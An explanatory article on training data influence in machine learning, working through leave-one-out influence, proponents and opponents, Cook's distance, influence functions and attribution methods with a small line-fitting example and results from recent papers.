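# Training Data Influence: Proponents, Opponents and the Effect of a Single Training Example

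## How a trained model depends on its examples

Training data influence is the effect that one or more training examples have on how well a trained machine-learning model performs. Researchers call an example that improves the chosen measure of quality a proponent, and one that worsens it an opponent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, lists "data attribution" and "data valuation" as synonyms for the subject, though *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) treats data valuation as one of the problems that attribution helps to solve. Much of the practical interest comes from the state of large datasets. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, data scraped from the web and labelled in a hurry contains outliers and wrong labels, and nobody can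 check all of it by hand.

To see what a single example can do to a model, it helps to know how training uses examples at all.

### Fitting a line

A training example is one item of the data a model learns from. Usually it is an input x paired with the target y that the model should produce. In *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the inputs are the floor area and age of a house and the target is its sale price. For an image classifier, the input is a picture and the target is a label. The symbol z_i stands for the i-th training example, the pair (x_i, y_i).

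A model turns an input into an output, its prediction, by a calculation that contains adjustable numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, and the symbol θ stands for all of them together. Training is the search for parameter values that bring the predictions close to the targets. Large neural networks have billions of parameters. The smallest useful model has one:

y = θx

This is a straight line through the origin with slope θ. LibreTexts' *Regression through the origin* suggests using such a line when two quantities are proportional, such as profit and sales.

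Choosing θ requires some number for how badly a given line misses. That number is the loss, and lower is better. For lines the usual choice is half the squared error:

L(z_i; θ) = ½ (θx_i − y_i)²

Squaring makes large misses expensive: a prediction that is off by 10 costs a hundred times as much as one that is off by 1. The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 that appears when one differentiates. The method of least squares picks the θ with the smallest total loss over the training examples. At that point the derivative of the total loss, Σ x_i(θx_i − y_i), equals zero, and solving for θ gives

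θ = Σxy / Σx²

In a set of four examples, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie exactly on the line y = 2x. The fourth, (5, 1.2), lies far below it; Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same point to illustrate an outlier. The products xy add up to 2 + 8 + 18 + 6 = 34 and the squares x² to 1 + 4 + 9 + 25 = 39, so the slope θ is 34/39, or about 0.87. Each example affects the slope only through the one term it adds to each sum.

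People usually want a model for its predictions on inputs outside the training set. A test point is an input and a target used to measure the trained model's behaviour. At x = 4 with target 8, the line above predicts 3.49 and its loss is about 10.2. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the target of a test point need not be the true answer. This is useful for tracing errors. If the target at x = 4 is 3.5, the loss is almost zero, and the examples that lowered it are the ones that led the model to its wrong answer. The test risk is the average loss over many test points, and it is used to judge the model as a whole.

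### One step of gradient descent

The formula for θ gives the best line in one calculation. Neural networks have no such formula, so training makes many small corrections to the parameters, a method called gradient descent. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. For the line, each example's gradient is a single number, the input times the error, or x_i(θx_i − y_i). When x_i is positive and the prediction is too high, the gradient is positive, and lowering θ reduces the loss.

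One step goes as follows. The training program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and computes the model's predictions and losses on them. It works out the gradient for each example, averages these gradients, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − (η / |B|) · Σ ∇L(z_i; θ_old), summed over the examples z_i in batch B

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, |B| is the number of examples in the batch, and η is the learning rate, a step size chosen before training starts.

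The update formula for a training step includes only the examples in that step's batch. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes this explicit by multiplying each example's gradient by a weight w_i. A weight of 1 leaves the example unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes its term from every batch that contains it. The weight does not appear in the formula for any other step.

So an example is used directly in only a few training steps. It also affects later steps indirectly, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, and the gradients of all the other examples depend on those parameters. The four examples above can show this. Let θ start at 0, let the learning rate be 0.05, and split the data into two batches, the first containing (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the second containing (3, 6) and (5, 1.2).

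| | Batch with (1, 2) first | Batch with (3, 6) first |
|---|---|---|
| θ after the first step | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| θ after the second step | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Gradient of (5, 1.2) when its turn comes | +0.25 | −6 |

The outlier's gradient has opposite signs in the two columns. When its batch comes first, θ is still 0, so the prediction at x = 5 is too low and the outlier helps push the slope up. When its batch comes second, the slope has already reached 0.25, which is slightly too steep for this point, so the outlier weakly pushes it down. The effect of an example therefore depends on what the model has already learned from the others.

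With some optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates), an example's gradient also contributes to updates after its own. Adam, which Ilyas and Engstrom use for their language-model case, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses these averages in every update.

### Batches, passes and the seed

Real training runs repeat this step many times. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch* trains a model on 1,000 examples in batches of 32, which makes 31 full batches and a last one of 8. One pass over the data, called an epoch, therefore takes 32 steps. The program then reshuffles the examples and starts again. After ten epochs it has taken 320 steps, and each example has been used in ten of them. The same cycle of prediction, loss, gradient and update trains deep networks too.

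The shuffling is random only in a limited sense. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which models trained on 200,000 strings of parentheses five times, in a different order each time. Two models with the same shuffle seed trained on all one million items in the same order.

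The seed usually fixes the starting values of the parameters as well as the order of the data. For neural networks, these values are small random numbers. Some kinds of model need more random draws. Image generators of the type trained in *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) add fresh random noise at every step, and the seed also determines this noise.

These choices have little lasting effect on the line. The two orders in the table gave slopes of 0.64 and 0.78 after one pass, but there is a single best slope, and training will settle on it from either value if it continues with a gradually shrinking learning rate. The choices matter more for a neural network, which can end up with many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. Two runs with different seeds then produce different networks, and longer training does not reliably make them more alike.

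*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss varied between training runs of a language model with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Across five runs that differed in both starting parameters and data order, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082. It was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source of randomness alone produced most of the spread. Dufour and colleagues found a similar overlap in a larger set of runs. They trained the same image generator with 25 seeds and scored the results by FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. The networks' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Varying only the noise gave a standard deviation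 of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the starting parameters and 0.22 for the data order.

Fixing the seed does not make training fully repeatable. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that identical seeds may still give different results on different hardware or in different releases. One reason is rounding. The sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which the machine adds them, and parallel chips do not always add in the same order. Dufour and colleagues trained a model 24 times, holding fixed everything a seed controls. The parameters still drifted apart, typically by 5 to 6 percent of their overall size, but rounding had little effect on performance for that model and measure. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.047, about a tenth of what different seeds produced.

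### The model as the output of a procedure

*Influential Instances*, a chapter of an online book on interpreting models, describes the learner as a function that takes in training data and returns a model. The rest of the subject takes this view for granted. Ilyas and Engstrom break the process into a choice of training data, a learning algorithm that turns the data into parameters, and a measurement on the result, such as the loss on one test point. A change in the data can then be traced through to the measurement.

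A trained model depends on the learning algorithm's settings and on random choices, as well as on the data. The settings include the form of the model, the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, and they can determine whether the model learns anything. In the textbook's run on 1,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.03 brought the loss on held-out data down to about 0.00005 in ten passes. With a rate of 0.003 the loss was still between 2 and 3, and with a rate of 3 the parameters grew without limit until the computation failed. Training yields one definite model only if the data, settings and random choices are all fixed and the hardware adds numbers in a consistent order.

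An example's influence can depend on the training run, so it is risky to call an example important without saying for which run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and arithmetic problems, and scored how strongly each block of 512 tokens affected the loss on held-out problems. Over short stretches of training, the scores agreed well with what happened when they removed blocks and retrained. But when they changed the seed, batch size or optimizer and scored the same blocks again, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.01 and 0.09. Most of the scored stretches used a single seed, so the result may not hold in general.

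To find out how an example affected a model, one can compare the model with another that the same procedure would have produced from slightly different data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution this way, as an estimate of how a model's output would change if one removed an example or gave it a different weight. Inspecting the finished model is not enough, because its parameters are the sum of all the training steps and nothing in them marks which part came from which example. Adding up the updates from an example's own steps is not enough either, because each update also altered the gradients of the examples that followed. For the line with slope 0.87, which predicts 3.49 at x = 4, the natural example to remove is the outlier at (5, 1.2). A network trained on millions of examples seldom has such an obvious candidate, but the same definition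 applies.

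## Influence as the difference made by leaving an example out

Leave-one-out influence is how much the loss on a test point changes when one example is missing from training. Hammoudeh and Lowd write it as a subtraction:

I(z_i, z_te) = L(z_te; θ_−i) − L(z_te; θ)

Here z_te is the test point, θ is the result of training on all n examples, and θ_−i is the result of the same training without example i. The formula subtracts the loss with the example from the loss without it. A positive number means that the model does worse when the example is missing, so the example helped (it is a proponent), and a negative number means that the example did harm.

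### The outlier on the line

The four examples (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (5, 1.2) are enough to work this out in full. The test point is again (4, 8). From here on, the loss is the squared error without the earlier factor of ½, which doubles every loss and every influence and changes nothing else.

With all four examples, the line misses the target by 4.513, which gives a loss of 20.37. Leaving out the outlier reduces the sum of products by 6 and the sum of squares by 25, so the slope becomes 28/14 = 2, the prediction is exactly 8, and the loss is 0. The influence of the outlier is 0 − 20.37 = −20.37. The other rows of the table use the same calculation, with differences taken before rounding.

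| Example left out | Slope | Prediction at x = 4 | Loss at (4, 8) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34/39 = 0.872 | 3.487 | 20.37 | |
| (1, 2) | 32/38 = 0.842 | 3.368 | 21.45 | +1.09 |
| (2, 4) | 26/35 = 0.743 | 2.971 | 25.29 | +4.92 |
| (3, 6) | 16/30 = 0.533 | 2.133 | 34.42 | +14.05 |
| (5, 1.2) | 28/14 = 2 | 8 | 0 | −20.37 |

The three good examples lie on the same line, yet the influence of (3, 6) is about thirteen times that of (1, 2). The fitted slope is a weighted average of the examples' own slopes y/x, with weights x². The good examples have slope 2 and weights 1, 4 and 9, and the outlier has slope 0.24 and weight 25. Leaving out (3, 6) removes 9 of the 14 units of weight that pull the fitted slope toward 2 and away from the outlier's slope.

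### What has to stay fixed

An influence of −20.37 is hard to interpret without knowing the quality measure, the test point and its target, the rest of the training data, the training procedure and the random seed. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the last three as fixed and leave them out of the notation. This shortens the formula, but it also makes it easy to forget that the influence depends on them.

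Changing the target alone can reverse the sign of an example's influence. With the alternative target of 3.5 from the previous section, the model without the outlier is off by 4.5 and the full model is hardly off at all, so the outlier's influence is +20.25. Influence depends just as much on the rest of the data. If the outlier had never been in the set, leaving out (3, 6) would change nothing, because (1, 2) and (2, 4) already give a slope of 2. The influence of +14.05 for (3, 6) therefore depends on this particular outlier being in the set.

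Changing the quality measure sometimes leaves the ranking of the training examples unchanged. With the absolute error in place of the squared error, the four influences become +0.12, +0.52, +1.35 and −4.51, which is the same order as before. The outlier's influence is now 3.3 times as large in magnitude as that of (3, 6), up from 1.4 times. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that two measures rank the training examples identically for any single test point if one measure always rises when the other does. The proof does not cover sums over several test points, where a different scale can change the order.

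Other changes of measure do alter the ranking. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on 20,000 small pictures of clothing and computed how one gradient step on each of 1,000 candidate examples would change the model's output. They measured that output in several ways, including the loss and the logit, which is the raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. The rankings by loss and by logit had a Kendall's tau of only 0.41, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The two measures gave the same sign for 57 percent of the examples, little better than chance. Because these calculations were exact, estimation error cannot explain the disagreement.

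In the same experiment, the ranking of examples depended on the training procedure. A ranking by the effect of one gradient step was almost unrelated (0.04) to a ranking by the standard approximation for refitting the model completely. The ranking also depended on the kind of change made to the data. Rankings by actual removal agreed closely (0.98) with rankings by a tiny increase in the example's weight, but agreement fell to 0.77 for the largest increase tried.

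Retraining with the same seed may not isolate the effect of leaving an example out. If the example is deleted from the data file, the program shuffles n − 1 examples instead of n, and their order may be completely different even with the same seed. The comparison then mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of the new order. Keeping the example in the data but setting its weight to zero in every batch avoids this. Whether to use a single seed or average over many is a separate question.

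### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

The idea comes from statistics, where the first interest was in the parameters. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed refitting a regression without one observation and measuring how far the estimates move. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, scales the move by the uncertainty of the fit. For a model with p parameters it is

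D_i = (θ_−i − θ)ᵀ XᵀX (θ_−i − θ) / (p s²)

where X is the table of inputs, one row per observation, and s² is the sum of squared errors divided by n − p. For the line through the origin this reduces to (θ_−i − θ)² Σx² / s². Cook read the result against confidence regions, the ranges of parameter values that fit the data at a stated level of confidence. Ideally, he wrote, removing any one observation should leave the estimate well inside the 10 percent region. On the line, D is 5.36 for the outlier, which takes the slope to about the edge of the 90 percent region, and 0.004 for (1, 2).

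Cook's main example used yearly employment figures from 1947 to 1962, with six economic variables as inputs. The year 1956 had the largest error relative to its expected spread, and 1962 had the most unusual inputs. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, although it did not rank first on either measure. Removing it would move the estimates to the edge of the 35 percent confidence region. Cook's distance combines the two measures, and 1951 was fairly high on both.

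The measure seems to call for n + 1 regressions, an objection Cook raised himself. For least squares, though, the fit on the full data already contains the answer. On the line, with r_i = y_i − θx_i as the error on example i,

θ − θ_−i = x_i r_i / (Σx² − x_i²)

For the outlier, r is 1.2 − 4.359 = −3.159, and 5 × (−3.159) / (39 − 25) = −1.128. Subtracting this from 0.872 gives 2, the same slope as refitting gave.

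Unlike leave-one-out influence, Cook's distance involves no test point and no target. It is also squared, so it cannot distinguish a helpful shift from a harmful one. Cook gave a version for the prediction at one chosen input, which is close to the modern definition but compares two predictions rather than their losses. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use the name "Cook's distance" for the difference θ − θ_−i, without scaling or squaring.

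Much of the early work shared Cook's concern with fits that depend on a handful of observations. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg warned that a fitted model can reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationship. The data sets were tiny, with only 24 observations in that paper. Two years later they published a book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Hammoudeh and Lowd trace leave-one-out influence back to what Cook and Weisberg called case deletion diagnostics in that book.

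Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the question to modern machine learning. They asked how a model's predictions would change without a given training point, and measured the change in the loss at a test point. They estimated this change without retraining, using the effect of giving the training point slightly more weight. Giving a helpful example more weight lowers the test loss, so its value in their basic formula is negative, and one has to flip the sign before comparing it with the definition above.

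One of Koh and Liang's cases shows why moving from parameters to predictions was useful. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission, after arranging the data to include only four children, three of whom were readmitted. The model misclassified many children in the test set. Looking at the parameters did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 input variables had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then estimated each training example's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child. The four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential examples. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive influence, and the other three had a strongly negative one.

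By then researchers were using many different terms for influence, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024, collected them. They call the effect of one training example on one test point "pointwise influence" and present the other notions as variations on it. Five of the seven main methods they compare measure or estimate leave-one-out influence. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* cites the survey for leave-one-out retraining, although the practice is decades older. Leave-one-out influence remains the usual quantity to estimate in 2026. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) describe it as what influence functions are meant to approximate, but they note growing doubts about it because it is sensitive to random variation in training and tends to miss the effects of groups of examples.

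### Other quantities from the same comparison

The survey's variations mostly keep the two models, one trained with the example and one without, and change what one measures on them. For the line, the results differ a good deal:

| Example left out | Change in slope | Cook's distance | Influence on (4, 8) | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.030 | 0.004 | +1.09 | +0.07 |
| (2, 4) | −0.129 | 0.07 | +4.92 | +1.23 |
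| (3, 6) | −0.338 | 0.48 | +14.05 | +7.90 |
| (5, 1.2) | +1.128 | 5.36 | −20.37 | +67.46 |

The last column shows self-influence, which is an example's influence on the loss at that same example (z_te = z_i). Without the outlier, the line predicts 10 at x = 5, where the outlier's target is 1.2, so the error is 8.8 and the loss is 77.44. Including the outlier reduces that loss to 9.98. No other example lowers its own loss by as much, and only the outlier raises the loss at (4, 8).

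Self-influence can therefore be used to look for wrong labels when no trustworthy test data is available. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, reason that a mislabelled example is an outlier and that training on it lowers the loss on its own wrong label, so it should rank near the top by self-influence. Koh and Liang had tried this on 4,147 training emails after flipping a tenth of the spam labels. They found the flipped labels faster by checking emails in order of estimated self-influence than by checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random. A high score does not prove that a label is wrong, because a correctly labelled but unusual example can have one too.

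Self-influence also measures memorization. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) uses a version based on accuracy instead of loss. This version is the probability that the trained model gives example i its recorded label, minus the same probability after training without example i. The label counts as memorized when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Averaged over the training set and over possible training sets, this difference equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, because a left-out example is new data to a model trained without it.

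Influence on many test points is usually the sum of the influences on each, and dividing by their number gives the effect on average loss. At any test point (x, 2x) on the true line, the outlier's influence is −1.27 times x², so it is −1.27 at x = 1 and −127 at x = 10. One distant test point can therefore outweigh dozens of near ones in the sum. An example that helps half the test points and harms the other half can have a total influence near zero.

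A ranking discards the sizes of the influences. On the test point (4, 8), the order from most helpful to most harmful is (3, 6), (2, 4), (1, 2), (5, 1.2). If the outlier were at (5, 9.9), only 0.1 below the line y = 2x instead of 8.8, the order would be the same, but every influence would be 7,744 times smaller and removing any one example would make no practical difference. A ranking is enough for deciding which examples to inspect first, but some example always comes last, even when none does significant harm.

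### Necessary examples and sufficient sets

Leave-one-out influence measures how much difference an example makes when the model is also trained on all the others. It doesn't measure how well a smaller set would work alone, so an example with weak influence can still be sufficient by itself. Training on (1, 2) alone gives a slope of 2 and predicts the test point perfectly, although that example has the weakest influence of the four.

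Research on coresets deals with sufficiency. A coreset is a small set of examples, often weighted, that can replace the full data. Its total loss must be within a fraction ε of the full data's total loss for every candidate solution, which here means every slope. For the line, (1, 2) with weight 14 and (5, 1.2) with weight 1 form a coreset with ε = 0, because the three good examples together contribute 14(θ − 2)² to the total loss and (1, 2) with weight 14 contributes the same.

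This coreset can omit (3, 6), the most helpful example in the table, because the extra weight on (1, 2) makes up for it. It has to keep the outlier because its purpose is to reproduce the fit on the full data, mistakes included. Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that methods for building coresets often pick one of several equally important examples and skip the rest as redundant, whereas most methods for estimating influence give similar examples similar scores. A low influence ranking is therefore a poor reason to delete examples in bulk, and an example left out of a coreset may still be important to the model trained on the full data.

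### The cost of n + 1 trainings

Computing leave-one-out influence for every example takes one training run on the full data and n further runs, each with a different example missing. Koh and Liang trained one of their classifiers on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, which would require 55,001 runs. The runs are independent, so many machines can share them. If all the resulting models are kept, each later test point needs only a prediction from every model and no new training. But the storage grows as n times the number of parameters. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 parameters, so storing all the models would take about 431 million numbers. With 300 million parameters and a million examples, it would take 300 trillion.

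A few kinds of model have an exact shortcut that avoids most of this computation. Cook's formula provides one for least squares, and Hammoudeh and Lowd describe one for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new input by looking at the most similar training examples. The running time of the nearest-neighbour method grows only slightly faster than n. Neural networks have no such shortcut. To check their estimates for one against real retraining, Koh and Liang cut the network down to 2,616 parameters and the data to a tenth of its size. Sindlinger and colleagues call one retraining per example infeasible for large language models. Randomness in training adds to the computation, because a single pair of runs gives only a noisy estimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

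## Proponents and opponents

A training example is a proponent if its influence is positive and an opponent if its influence is negative. Almost every example in a large dataset is one or the other, since hardly any has an influence of exactly zero, but the influence is usually too small to matter.

### Names and signs

Koh and Liang call training points helpful or harmful. Pruthi and colleagues preferred "proponent" and "opponent" as more neutral words, because test points can be mislabelled. When the label is wrong, a "helpful" example, one that lowers the loss, moves the model towards the mistake. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) call the two groups supporters and opposers in *AIDE*, a method for explaining a classifier's predictions through its training examples.

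Hammoudeh and Lowd list "excitatory" and "inhibitory" as synonyms for proponents and opponents, but Pruthi and colleagues point out that the terms match only when the model classifies the test point correctly. "Excitatory" and "inhibitory" come from a method that explains the model's score for a class, not its loss. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, a training example that raises the "dog" score is excitatory, but it is also an opponent because it raises the loss on the correct label, "cat".

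Some papers use "proponent" differently. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), the proponents of a query are the training sentences that state the same fact, regardless of their effect on the model. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a language model slightly towards and away from a text it has generated, then rank training passages by how much the model's loss on each passage changes. They discard the sign of the change but still call the top passages proponents, so some of these may be opponents in the sense used here.

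The sign convention also varies between papers. In Koh and Liang's basic formula, a proponent has a negative score, and *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps that convention in its general formula. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), a proponent has a positive score. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses both conventions. The formula in its background section has a minus sign, while the score for its own method, TrackStar, has none and ranks proponents highest. A reader who sorts examples by score without checking the convention can easily mistake opponents for proponents.

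### The labels depend on the test point

A training example can be an opponent without being bad data, as the four-point example shows. The table gives the influence of each training example on three test points.

| Example | Test point (4, 8) | Test point (5, 1.2) | Test point (4, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1.09 | −0.92 | +0.02 |
| (2, 4) | +4.92 | −3.66 | +0.28 |
| (3, 6) | +14.05 | −7.83 | +1.87 |
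| (5, 1.2) | −20.37 | +67.46 | +20.25 |

The outlier lowers the slope of the fitted line, and the other examples raise it. The line is too low at (4, 8), so examples that raise the slope help there. It is too high at (5, 1.2), so every influence changes sign. The outlier becomes a strong proponent, and (3, 6), the most helpful example in the first column, becomes the strongest opponent.

In the last column, the target is almost equal to the model's prediction. Leaving out any of the four examples moves the prediction away from it, so all four are proponents. With squared error, this always happens when the target is the model's own output, because the loss is then zero and no removal can lower it.

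No example can be an opponent for every test point, at least when training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss. Let S be the total loss on all the other examples and ℓ the loss on example i. The parameters θ minimise S + ℓ, and θ_−i minimises S alone. Therefore

S(θ) + ℓ(θ) ≤ S(θ_−i) + ℓ(θ_−i)  and  S(θ_−i) ≤ S(θ)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling S leaves ℓ(θ) ≤ ℓ(θ_−i). Including example i in training therefore never raises the loss on that example, so no example is an opponent for itself. A quick way to check the sign convention of an unfamiliar score is to compute an example's score on itself, which should have the sign used for proponents.

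### Hard cases

A mislabelled training example can be either a proponent or an opponent. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* examined a classifier of handwritten digits whose training data included wrong labels. For a test image of a 5, the top proponents were correctly labelled 5s with one exception, and the top opponents were all 5s with wrong labels. For another test image, the proponents were all 4s mislabelled as 9, presumably because the target there was 9.

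Pruthi and colleagues saw both effects in a single model. They changed a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. A network trained on the result fitted 99.6 percent of its training labels, including the wrong ones, but its accuracy on new images was 87.0 percent, compared with 93.4 percent when trained on correct labels. As expected, the mislabelled photographs were strong proponents for their own wrong labels. When the researchers ranked the training examples by estimated self-influence, the top fifth contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled photographs.

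A training example can be an opponent even if it is correctly labeled and belongs to the same class as the test example. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell 1s from 7s and examined its prediction for a test image of a 7. Many of the harmful training images were also 7s when the calculation took account of how the other examples constrain the model. A calculation based only on shared dark pixels would have counted every 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful.

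A correctly labeled training example can be an opponent, as in a model that takes two pixels as input. The model gives each pixel a weight, adds up the weights of the dark pixels, and should output 1 for a 7. If the only training example is a 7 with both pixels dark, gradient descent starting from zero gives each pixel a weight of 0.5. Adding a second 7 in which only the first pixel is dark changes the weights to 1 and 0, which fit both examples. For a test 7 in which only the second pixel is dark, the output then falls from 0.5 to 0 and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1, so the second example has an influence of −0.75.

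The same thing happens in models that use no labels. *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* (2021) studied models that learn to compress images and rebuild them. For most digits, the strongest proponents and opponents of a test image both tended to show the same digit as the test image. The proponents looked much like the test image, while many opponents differed in thickness, shape or style. Nematov and colleagues sort examples by the sign of their influence and by whether their label matches the test point's. For a wrong prediction, they show the user examples from all four groups.

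The same example can also be a proponent for accuracy and an opponent for loss. Suppose a classifier trained without the example gives the right class a probability of 0.40 and the two other classes 0.45 and 0.15. With the example, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The model now picks the right class, so the example is a proponent for accuracy. But the usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, which has risen from 0.92 to 1.05, so the example is an opponent for loss.

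Sindlinger and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested small language models on pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The model is right if it gives the first a higher probability than the second. A training sentence that makes both more likely is a proponent for the correct sentence but may not raise its probability relative to the incorrect one. They therefore also ranked training examples by influence on the correct sentence minus influence on the incorrect one. For facts and two of the four grammatical patterns, this ranking largely agreed with the ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone. For reflexives like "himself" and for words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, only ranking by the difference reliably found sentences with the relevant pattern.

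When a model gives a false answer, it is often useful to look for the proponents of that answer. Chang and colleagues did this for 1,592 factual questions that a model with 8 billion parameters got wrong, and found a passage in the training data that supported the model's answer in 28.5 percent of cases. Many of these supported answers were not really wrong. The model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, and the top proponent described the Victoria Park in London. Deleting that passage would remove a true statement, so it is worth checking that an answer is false before deleting its proponents. Other proponents had more obvious problems. When the model took "Présent" to be in English, one proponent was a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in English" in several variations.

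Removing opponents of the true answer can differ from removing proponents of a false one. If there are only two possible answers, an example that makes one more likely makes the other less likely. But with thousands of possible answers, an example can make both the true answer and a false one more likely by lowering the total probability of the rest.

Finally, an example may help on one test point but do harm on average. Suppose the test set has five points on the line y = 2x, from (1, 2) to (5, 10), and a sixth at (5, 1.2). The training outlier's influence is +67.46 on the sixth point and −70.01 on the other five together, for an average of −0.42. It is a proponent for the sixth point and, narrowly, an opponent for the average. Without (5, 10) in the test set, the average becomes +5.86. *Data Dropout* (2018) sums each example's influences over a validation set, a set of examples held back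 from training, then deletes the "unfavorable" examples and trains the network again. Which examples it deletes therefore depends on the choice of validation set.

### Influence, resemblance and evidence

Proponents need not resemble the test point, or state the answer to a factual question, though people who look through them usually expect this. A training example that closely resembles the test point can even be an opponent. Among handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues' method picked opponents that matched the test image closely, pixel by pixel.

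Chang and colleagues compared how well two search methods find passages that support a fact and passages that influence a model's answer. For 5,415 facts, they searched all 365 million passages of their model's training data with TrackStar and with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query, gives more credit for rare words, and doesn't use the model. A passage that supported the fact appeared among BM25's top ten for 84.5 percent of the queries, against 51.5 percent for TrackStar. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage. This raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percent for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 percent for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices had more effect than even the sentences known to state the fact.

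This measure somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar compares gradients at the end of training and one extra training step tests little else. The measure also captures the effect of adding a passage at the end, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start. Berdoz and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia summaries. One passage retrieved with BM25 changed the probability of a generated text by 159 percent on average, while one retrieved with a simplified version of TrackStar changed it by 3.9 percent. They counted changes in either direction, so their result is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, but word overlap can evidently be a good guide to influence in some settings.

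How well word overlap identifies influential training examples depends partly on how the test data is built. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, consistently corrupted labels in the training data so that shared words no longer revealed the source. Attribution methods then outperformed BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share, and removing the examples they found and retraining produced the largest changes in the model's factual answers. The behaviour being measured matters too. Kowal and colleagues argue that measuring loss on a particular text favours training examples with similar wording. They instead used a direction in the model's internal activity representing a trait, such as "evil". After fine-tuning models on data that was half harmful, they found that this measure better identified the examples whose removal made the retrained model less evil.

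Many influential passages that do not state a fact are still related to it in an understandable way. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, Chang and colleagues' model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top proponent for that answer was about a different man called Alemayehu. The name alone may have suggested Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top proponent said that he was born in Amsterdam. As models grew and trained for longer, more of the proponents TrackStar found stated the fact.

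For a model trained on Wikipedia, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence on each fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Of these sentences, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two names and 19 percent mentioned both. Sentences with one name are far more common, and a model can learn from them which answers are likely in general. But 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to their scoring method, which adjusts for gradient size and so gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

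### When the top-ranked example looks irrelevant

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, checked the quality of such lists on a larger scale. They compared LoRIF, a method for estimating influence in large models with less storage, with an older method, LoGRA. They took 1,000 queries for each of two language models and found the training example that each method ranked highest for each query. A third language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the query and both examples, but not the influence scores, and rated each example's relevance from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). The table shows how often each method's top-ranked example received a 1.

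| Model | LoRIF | LoGRA |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.8% | 31.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 16.0% | 41.3% |

For one query, a problem about groups of matrices, LoGRA's top example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon password, while LoRIF's was another problem about matrices.

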